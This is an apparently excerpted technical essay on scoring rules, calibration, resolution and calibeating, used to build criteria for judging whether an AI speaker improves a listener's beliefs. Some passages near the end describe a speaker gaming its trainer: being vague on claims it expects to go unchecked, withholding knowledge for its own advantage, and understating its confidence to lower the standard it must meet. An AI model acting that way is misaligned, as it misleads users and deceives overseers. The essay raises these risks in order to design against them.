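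Levinstein argues that the right score depends on the decisions a believer expects to face. He builds on a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish published in 1989. A simple decision has a threshold $q$, the probability above which it is worth acting. For the umbrella it was 25%. Levinstein scales the losses so that failing to act on a true claim costs $1-q$ and acting on a false one costs $q$. People don't know in advance which decisions they will face, so let $w(q)$ be the weight of decisions with threshold $q$, which combines how likely they are with how much is at stake. The expected loss from believing a claim to degree $x$ is then

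$$\int_x^1(1-q)\,w(q)\,dq \ \text{ if it is true,}\qquad \int_0^x q\,w(q)\,dq \ \text{ if it is false.}$$

The believer loses by failing to act on every decision with a threshold above $x$ if the claim is true, and by acting on every decision with a threshold below $x$ if it is false. By Schervish's theorem, any such pair of losses is a proper score, and it is strictly proper if essentially every threshold has some weight. With $w(q)=2$ throughout, the integrals are $(1-x)^2$ and $x^2$, which is the Brier score. With $w(q)=1/(q(1-q))$, they give the logarithmic score, in which a decision with a threshold of 99% has about 25 times the weight of one with a threshold of 50%. The spherical score gives thresholds near 50% almost three times the weight of those near 0% or 100%.

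Overconfidence leads the listener who said 0.99 into bad decisions with thresholds between 80% and 99%, such as paying 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Flattening prevents those but makes the listener miss good decisions with thresholds between 50% and 80%. When all thresholds have equal weight, the penalty is 0.19² = 0.0361 for the overconfidence and 0.3² = 0.09 for the flattening. These are the listener's REL and RES, so the Brier score's relative weighting of calibration and discrimination amounts to a guess about which decisions people face. The logarithmic score gives so much more weight to the high thresholds that it penalizes the overconfidence more than the flattening.

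The choice of accuracy score can affect which of two speakers ranks higher, even when both are honest and perfectly calibrated. In Levinstein's example, Alice gives her baseball team a 50% chance of having won. One source will tell her who pitched, which will move her estimate to 75% or 25%. The other has a 20% chance of telling her the result and otherwise tells her nothing. Lower scores are better, so the first source is better on expected Brier score (0.1875 against 0.2) and the second on expected logarithmic score (0.55 against 0.56). A speaker that could pass on only one source's information would choose the first if rewarded by Brier score and the second if rewarded by logarithmic score.

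Levinstein thinks the logarithmic score roughly suits beliefs about whether your house will burn down, because the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters when you buy insurance. For rain, it mostly matters which side of 50% you are on. Claims also differ in importance, and a rain forecast is far more useful to a believer than knowing whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd. A trainer who averages over all claims equally would reward a speaker as much for information about the sand as for the forecast.

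Some philosophers want a single accuracy score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of axioms that single out the Brier score. It also describes a result by Williams and Pettigrew that allows every additive, continuous and strictly proper score. Levinstein's argument seems more useful to a trainer, who presumably wants to leave people with beliefs they can use. But a chatbot has many users, and they face different decisions.

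### Improvement for every decision

No single score can represent all of those users. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecaster who is certain about every event and right 80% of the time, when half of the events happen. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Suppose somebody has to bet on each event. Betting that it will happen wins 90 cents or loses 10, and betting that it won't wins 10 cents or loses 90. A person who trusts the forecaster makes an average of 30 cents a bet. A person who always believes 50% bets on every event happening and makes an average of 40 cents. This gambler would do better with the vaguer forecast, even though its Brier score is worse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper score has failures of this kind.

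The U-calibration error is the most that anyone could lose, under any bounded proper score, by following the forecasts instead of always assuming the base rate. Checking one simple score for each threshold gives this error to within a factor of two. But because the comparison is with the base rate, the error is zero both for a listener who believes the base rate about everything and for a perfectly calibrated listener who knows a great deal. The speaker is therefore again indifferent between them.

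A trainer could instead require that the listener do no worse at any decision threshold than they would with their starting beliefs. This would stop a speaker from flattening the beliefs of the listener whose groups were 60% and 40% true. At a threshold of 55%, that listener was right to act on the better group, and after the flattening they no longer would. Recalibrating their beliefs to 60% and 40% would still be allowed, since it makes no decision worse.

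The requirement is demanding, though. Take the speaker that taught a listener to sort claims into groups that were 95% and 5% true, but left them saying 0.99 and 0.01. Before the conversation, the listener would have refused to pay 97 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true. Now they would buy one for any claim in the 95% group, and lose 2 cents on average. The speaker would fail the requirement because of this narrow range of decisions, even though it made the listener's beliefs far more accurate overall.

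## Requirements that protect discrimination separately

A speaker can pass a test based on the Brier score while making some listeners' beliefs less informative, because a large fall in calibration error (REL) can outweigh a loss of discrimination (RES). A legitimacy criterion could instead protect discrimination separately, so that better calibration can't make up for losing it. To let speakers teach, the criterion also has to tolerate a little miscalibration, because people are often slightly miscalibrated about what they have just learned.

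### No worsening of either term

Under the simplest rule of this kind, a conversation may not raise REL or lower RES. The earlier listener said 0.99 and 0.01 about groups that were 60% and 40% true. A speaker could no longer move both answers to 0.5, because RES would fall from 0.01 to 0. The speaker could still correct them to 0.6 and 0.4.

The rule is too strict for listeners who start out calibrated. Suppose a listener knows only that half of the claims are true, so they give each one a probability of 0.5. A speaker teaches them to sort the claims into two groups, one 95% true and the other 5% true, but the listener then gives the claims in these groups probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Their Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.0491, but REL rises from 0 to 0.0016, so the rule forbids the lesson. It would permit the same lesson for a listener who started with a REL of 0.01, because their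 REL would fall.

We could add a tolerance by setting a ceiling, so that REL must end each conversation either below 0.0025 or no higher than it began. A REL of 0.0025 is what an error of 5 percentage points in every group produces. If we instead let each conversation add 0.0025 to REL, four conversations could take a calibrated listener to an error of 10 points.

Another option is to let REL rise by as much as RES does, which is the same as requiring that the Brier score doesn't worsen and RES doesn't fall. This allows the lesson, but it also allows poor calibration. A calibrated listener at 0.8 and 0.2 could learn the better sorting and then report only 0.62 and 0.38, because their Brier score would still improve from 0.16 to 0.1564.

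RES is also a total, so a speaker can raise it while replacing one distinction with another. The listener who says 0.8 and 0.2 is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a speaker makes them rightly certain about 40 of every 100 claims, 20 true and 20 false, and persuades them to give each of the other 60 a probability of 0.5. Half of those 60 are true, so REL stays at zero, and RES rises from 0.09 to 0.10. The Brier score improves, but the spherical score worsens slightly, from 0.1754 to 0.1757. Foster and Hart use the same proportions to show that scores can rank calibrated forecasters differently.

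The listener's beliefs are now less useful for betting. Suppose they can bet for or against each claim, and either win or lose 50 cents. Before the conversation, they made an average of 30 cents a claim. Afterwards, they make 50 cents on each of the 40 claims and break even on the rest, for an average of 20 cents.

### The sharpest calibrated beliefs

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. For yes-or-no claims, beliefs near 0 or 1 are sharp.

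In one simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, an ideal forecaster forecasts a quantity from the current state of the atmosphere, giving a distribution with a variance of 1. Another forecaster ignores the current state and always gives the long-run distribution, which has a variance of 2. Over 10,000 forecasts, both pass a standard calibration check, so only sharpness distinguishes them. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that the sharpest calibrated forecaster is the ideal one if the calibration requirement is strict enough. None of the three kinds of calibration they define is strict enough by itself.

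Sharpness depends only on the listener's beliefs, whereas resolution depends on how often the claims in each group are true. Suppose we measure sharpness by the variance of the beliefs. The listener who said 0.9 and 0.1 about groups that were 80% and 20% true then has a sharpness of 0.16 and a resolution of 0.09. The listener who got the same two numbers from a horoscope has the same sharpness but a resolution of zero. In a perfectly calibrated listener, each belief equals the share of true claims in its group, so sharpness equals resolution. Without the calibration condition, a speaker could increase sharpness just by making listeners overconfident.

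Because sharpness doesn't depend on outcomes, a trainer can measure it immediately after a conversation. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (Syrjänen, 2025) proposes a measure that runs from 0, when all outcomes are equally likely, to 1 for certainty. For a yes-or-no claim, it is the gap between the probabilities of yes and no, so a belief of 0.9 scores 0.8. Flattening that belief to 0.5 lowers the score to 0, but correcting it to 0.8 also lowers the score, to 0.6, so a drop is only a reason to investigate. The measure can also miss vagueness about rare events. Someone who gives every rare event a 5% chance scores 0.9 without distinguishing between them.

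Sharpness subject to calibration needs a tolerance too if it is used as a legitimacy criterion, because the listener who learned to say 0.99 and 0.01 isn't quite calibrated. It also describes the best beliefs but sets no limit on how far short of them a speaker may leave the listener. We could turn it into a test by requiring the listener's final beliefs to be calibrated and at least as sharp as their old beliefs would be after recalibration.

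A trainer doesn't have to use the same measure for the criterion and the reward. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned prediction models on several proper scores and found that training on a score didn't always give the best results on that score. The trainer could therefore choose the reward by experiment and check the listener's beliefs separately.

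### Recalibration as a minimum standard

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. This is easy in hindsight, since we can replace each forecast of rain with the frequency of rain on all the days that had the same forecast. Their method does nearly as well without hindsight. Each time the forecaster says 70%, it substitutes the frequency of rain on the *previous* days when the forecaster said 70%.

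The proof compares the cost of using these running averages with the cost of using the final average. For a group of $n$ claims, let $\bar y_i$ be the share of true claims among the first $i$. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-\bar y_n)^2=\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(1-\frac1i\Big)(y_i-\bar y_{i-1})^2$$

The left side is the total squared error of the best single number, chosen in hindsight. The method's squared error on each claim is $(y_i-\bar y_{i-1})^2$, so its total exceeds the left side by the sum of $\frac1i(y_i-\bar y_{i-1})^2$, which is at most $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\le \ln n+1$. With $K$ groups and $T$ claims in total, the method's Brier score therefore exceeds the original forecaster's refinement (UNC − RES) by at most $K(\ln T+1)/T$, whatever the outcomes are.

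The extra loss matters when there are few claims. The listener who says 0.9 and 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.17. If we apply the method to this listener, the average score is about 0.175 over 100 claims and 0.162 over 1,000, and it matches the listener's own score at about 160 claims. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that recalibration amounts to a separate learning problem for each distinct forecast, and that no method can avoid a loss that grows with the number of distinct forecasts. A listener who uses many different probabilities is therefore harder to recalibrate than one who uses two.

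The method can't add discrimination, because it uses only the forecaster's groups. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) analyses solar flare forecasts that illustrate this. Over 577 days, a forecast from Trinity College Dublin had a worse Brier score than one from the Korean Space Weather Agency, 0.193 compared with 0.184. But the Dublin forecast discriminated better, and its main weakness was calibration. The paper's figures imply that recalibrating both in hindsight would improve the Dublin score to 0.159 and the Korean score only to 0.176.

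Foster and Hart (2026) extend calibeating to other proper scores. The running averages work for every proper score whose penalties change at a limited rate as the forecast changes. To cover all bounded proper scores, a forecaster needs a randomised method that sorts claims by the old and new forecasts together. Keeping both groupings would have helped the listener who became certain about 40 claims. If they had kept their old 80% and 20% groups among the remaining claims, they would have done at least as well in every decision.

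Calibeating suggests a minimum standard for a helpful speaker. After the conversation, the listener's Brier score should be no worse than their old beliefs would have scored after recalibration. Since UNC doesn't change, this means

$$\text{RES}_{\text{after}}-\text{REL}_{\text{after}}\;\ge\;\text{RES}_{\text{before}}$$

Because REL can't be negative, the condition prevents RES from falling. It also limits miscalibration without a separate tolerance, because new resolution must offset any miscalibration that remains. The ignorant listener who learned to say 0.99 and 0.01 passes easily, with 0.2009 on the left side and 0 on the right.

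A speaker can meet this standard without knowing anything about the claims, as long as it has a record of the listener's past confidence and accuracy. It can then say "when you are 90% sure about claims like these, you are right 80% of the time". If a speaker has this record, its ignorance about the claims doesn't justify telling people that each one is 50% likely to be true.

The standard is too strict as a rule about what a speaker *may* do. If a speaker moves the listener from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.85 and 0.15, it corrects half of the listener's error and leaves them just as able to tell the cases apart. But their Brier score is then 0.1625, worse than the 0.16 that full recalibration would achieve, so the speaker fails the standard. A speaker that says nothing to a miscalibrated listener would also fail.

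### No loss in any decision

The strictest rule requires that the listener do no worse in any decision than with their old beliefs. The statistician David Blackwell studied this kind of comparison in the early 1950s. In his ordering, one calibrated forecaster is more informative than another if people who rely on the first do at least as well in every decision. This is equivalent to the test DeGroot and Fienberg used, which is whether we could imitate the second forecaster by adding noise to the first one's forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that, under a strict definition of "sharper", the sharper of two calibrated forecasters is better for every decision.

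Blackwell's ordering doesn't cover miscalibrated forecasters or measure how much more informative one forecaster is than another. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) therefore defines the informativeness gap, the largest advantage one forecaster has over another in any decision. The definition includes only decisions in which each action's payoff differs by at most 1 depending on whether the event happens. For example, a bet that wins $0.10 or loses $0.90 qualifies because its two payoffs differ by $1. The gap has a direction, and two forecasters can each have an advantage over the other in different decisions.

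Their rain example compares two forecasters in a place where it rains on half of the days. The first always says 50%. The second says 100% or 0% on 99% of days and is right every time, but on the remaining days it says 49% when the chance is 51%, or 51% when the chance is 49%. The second is slightly miscalibrated, yet people do at least as well with it as with the first, whatever decision they face.

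A third forecaster says 99% on every wet day and 1% on every dry day. With Feng and colleagues' numbers, someone who follows this forecaster never does worse than someone who follows the flat one, although the paper says they sometimes would. At any decision threshold between 1% and 99%, they make the right choice every day. At thresholds outside that range, they make the same choice as someone who follows the flat forecaster. The paper's formula also gives the flat forecaster an advantage of zero.

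Overconfidence at the extremes does cause losses. A listener who says 0.99 about claims that are 95% true overpays for tickets on them. At the worst price, just under 99 cents, this listener loses about 4 cents a ticket, while a flat listener, who believes 0.5, sells the tickets and gains about 4 cents. These claims are half of the total, so the flat listener's advantage averages about 4 cents across all claims. At even odds, the informed listener's average advantage is 45 cents.

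The table shows which changes each rule permits in the cases so far, applied without any tolerance. The last column gives the old beliefs' largest advantage over the new ones, so a rule against any loss permits only the changes with a zero there.

| Change in beliefs | Brier score | REL and RES no worse | Calibrated and as sharp | Calibeating standard | Largest loss in any decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
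| 0.9 / 0.1 (groups 80% and 20% true) → 0.5 | Worse | Fails | Fails | Fails | 0.30 |
| The same → 0.85 / 0.15 | Better | Passes | Fails | Fails | 0 |
| The same → 0.8 / 0.2 | Better | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0 |
| The same → 0.99 / 0.01 (new groups 95% and 5% true) | Better | Passes | Fails | Passes | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for everything → 0.99 / 0.01 (new groups 95% and 5% true) | Better | Fails | Fails | Passes | 0.04 |
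| 0.99 / 0.01 (groups 60% and 40% true) → 0.5 | Better | Fails | Fails | Fails | 0.10 |
| The same → 0.6 / 0.4 | Better | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 → certain about 40%, 0.5 for the rest | Better | Passes | Passes | Passes | 0.10 |

All four rules block both cases of flattening, including the one that improves the Brier score. The calibeating standard also accepts both useful lessons, and the only harmless change it rejects is the partial correction. Only the decision rule detects the loss in the last row. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would accept both lessons too. But any tolerance large enough to accept them would also let a speaker erase a distinction as weak as 54% against 46%, since the resulting loss is also at most 0.04.

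The decision rule can also detect harm from recalibration. In theory, replacing each belief with the true frequency in its group never makes a decision worse, but in practice those frequencies have to be estimated. Feng and colleagues tested six common recalibration methods on four language models' forecasts of weather and Bitcoin prices. Several of the methods made the forecasts less useful for some decisions in a substantial share of cases, even when they reduced ECE.

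The measure can also jump when beliefs barely change. Suppose a listener assigns a probability of 50.1% to every true claim and 49.9% to every false one. They would win every bet at even odds. If all their beliefs move by a tenth of a percentage point to 50%, they can no longer tell which side to bet on. Feng and colleagues prove that any measure that ranks informativeness correctly must have jumps of this kind. A trainer who asks people for whole percentages would miss this jump, because 50.1% and 49.9% both round to 50%.

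### Estimating resolution

In small samples, chance differences between groups look like discrimination. Suppose a listener sorts $N$ claims into $K$ groups at random. If the outcomes are independent, their measured RES will average

$$\frac{(K-1)\,m(1-m)}{N}$$

Measured discrimination (RES) can be above zero by chance, even when a listener's beliefs are unrelated to the truth. With 100 claims sorted into ten groups by belief and a base rate of 50%, the expected RES of such a listener is 0.0225, more than twice the true RES of a listener whose groups are 60% and 40% true. If the listener holds a different degree of belief in every claim, each group contains only one claim and measured discrimination is perfect. A trainer that penalises drops in measured discrimination could therefore penalise a speaker for persuading a listener to give up beliefs based on a horoscope.

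*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that the usual calculation overstates how good the forecasts could become after recalibration, and recommends better estimators. One remedy is to estimate the contribution of luck in each group as $m_k(1-m_k)/(n_k-1)$, then subtract the weighted average of these estimates from both REL and RES, with a small adjustment to RES for luck in the base rate. This can't work for groups with only one claim.

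Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid choosing bins. They list the forecasts from lowest to highest, with each forecast starting as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher share of true claims than the next group up, they merge the two, and they continue until the shares never fall as the forecasts rise. If a listener's beliefs in four claims are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the claims turn out false, true, false and true, the middle two merge into a group that is 50% true. This method gives no credit for discrimination to someone whose beliefs are backwards, because all their groups merge into one. But it would credit the listener in the example with some discrimination from only four claims, so it doesn't remove the problem of small samples.

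Weak distinctions take a lot of data to confirm. Suppose claims fall into two groups of equal size, with 60% of the claims true in one and 40% in the other. The difference reaches twice its standard error at about 100 claims in total. If the rates are 55% and 45%, it takes about 400. A trainer with only 50 claims couldn't reliably tell whether a speaker had erased a real distinction this weak or a superstition.

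### Topics and missing outcomes

Pooling claims from different topics gives larger samples, but gains on one topic can then hide losses on another. In the earlier example, a speaker taught a listener about 50 financial claims and left the listener vague about 50 medical ones. Over all 100 claims, RES rises from 0.09 to about 0.101 and REL falls to zero, so the change passes both the no-worsening rule and the calibeating standard, but the decision rule detects a loss of 0.075. If 80 of the claims were financial, even the decision rule would detect no loss, although the listener could no longer tell one medical claim from another.

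The trainer should therefore apply the rules within each topic. *Forecast verification* similarly advises meteorologists to divide forecasts by season or region, while keeping enough forecasts in each subset for the results to be trustworthy. For a chatbot that discusses hundreds of topics, the trainer could need tens of thousands of claims with known answers.

Many claims are never shown to be true or false. A trainer can at least compare the listener's old and new beliefs on the same resolved claims, much as Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts only on days when every forecast was available. But if a speaker can predict which claims the trainer will check, it could inform people about those and be vague about the rest.

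Sharpness is a partial check on this, because a trainer can measure it for unresolved claims too. If people's beliefs become much vaguer on unresolved claims than on resolved ones, the trainer should look at the conversations about the unresolved claims. Some of that vagueness may be justified, since questions that stay open are often harder.

### Earlier beliefs or the speaker's knowledge

Except for the goal of maximum sharpness, these rules compare the listener's new beliefs with their old ones. They stop a speaker from taking knowledge away but allow it to withhold what it knows. An example from Dimitriadis and colleagues shows how much withholding can matter. Four independent pieces of information determine the chance of an event, and each forecaster knows between one and four of them. All the forecasters are calibrated, and each extra piece improves the forecast for every decision.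 From their formulas, we calculate that RES is 0.032 with one piece, 0.065 with two, 0.102 with three and 0.148 with all four.

Suppose the listener knows one of four pieces and the speaker knows all four. If the speaker shares only one more, the listener's resolution doubles and no decision gets worse, so the change passes every rule. Yet the listener has less than half the resolution the speaker could have given them. This could be reasonable in a short conversation, or the speaker could be withholding the other two pieces for its own advantage.

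Gneiting and colleagues rank forecasters by absolute performance, even if some had better information, because they take the viewpoint of a user who has to choose one. Judging a speaker should take into account how much it knows, so that it doesn't fail for teaching little when it knows little, or pass despite knowing a lot just because the listener started out ignorant.

The higher standard could come from a version of calibeating for several forecasters. Chen and colleagues describe a method that scores nearly as well as the best of the forecasters would after recalibration. By analogy, a speaker could have to leave the listener with beliefs as good as the better of the listener's old beliefs and the speaker's own, after both are recalibrated. If the listener's old beliefs would score 0.16 after recalibration and the speaker's would score 0.0475, only correcting the listener's overconfidence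 would meet the minimum standard but fall well short of this one.

To apply the higher standard, a trainer has to find out what information the speaker has. Relying on the speaker's stated confidence would reward it for understating that confidence, because it would then have to teach the listener less. The internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured from output probabilities is probably harder to understate, but a model might still learn to lower it during training.
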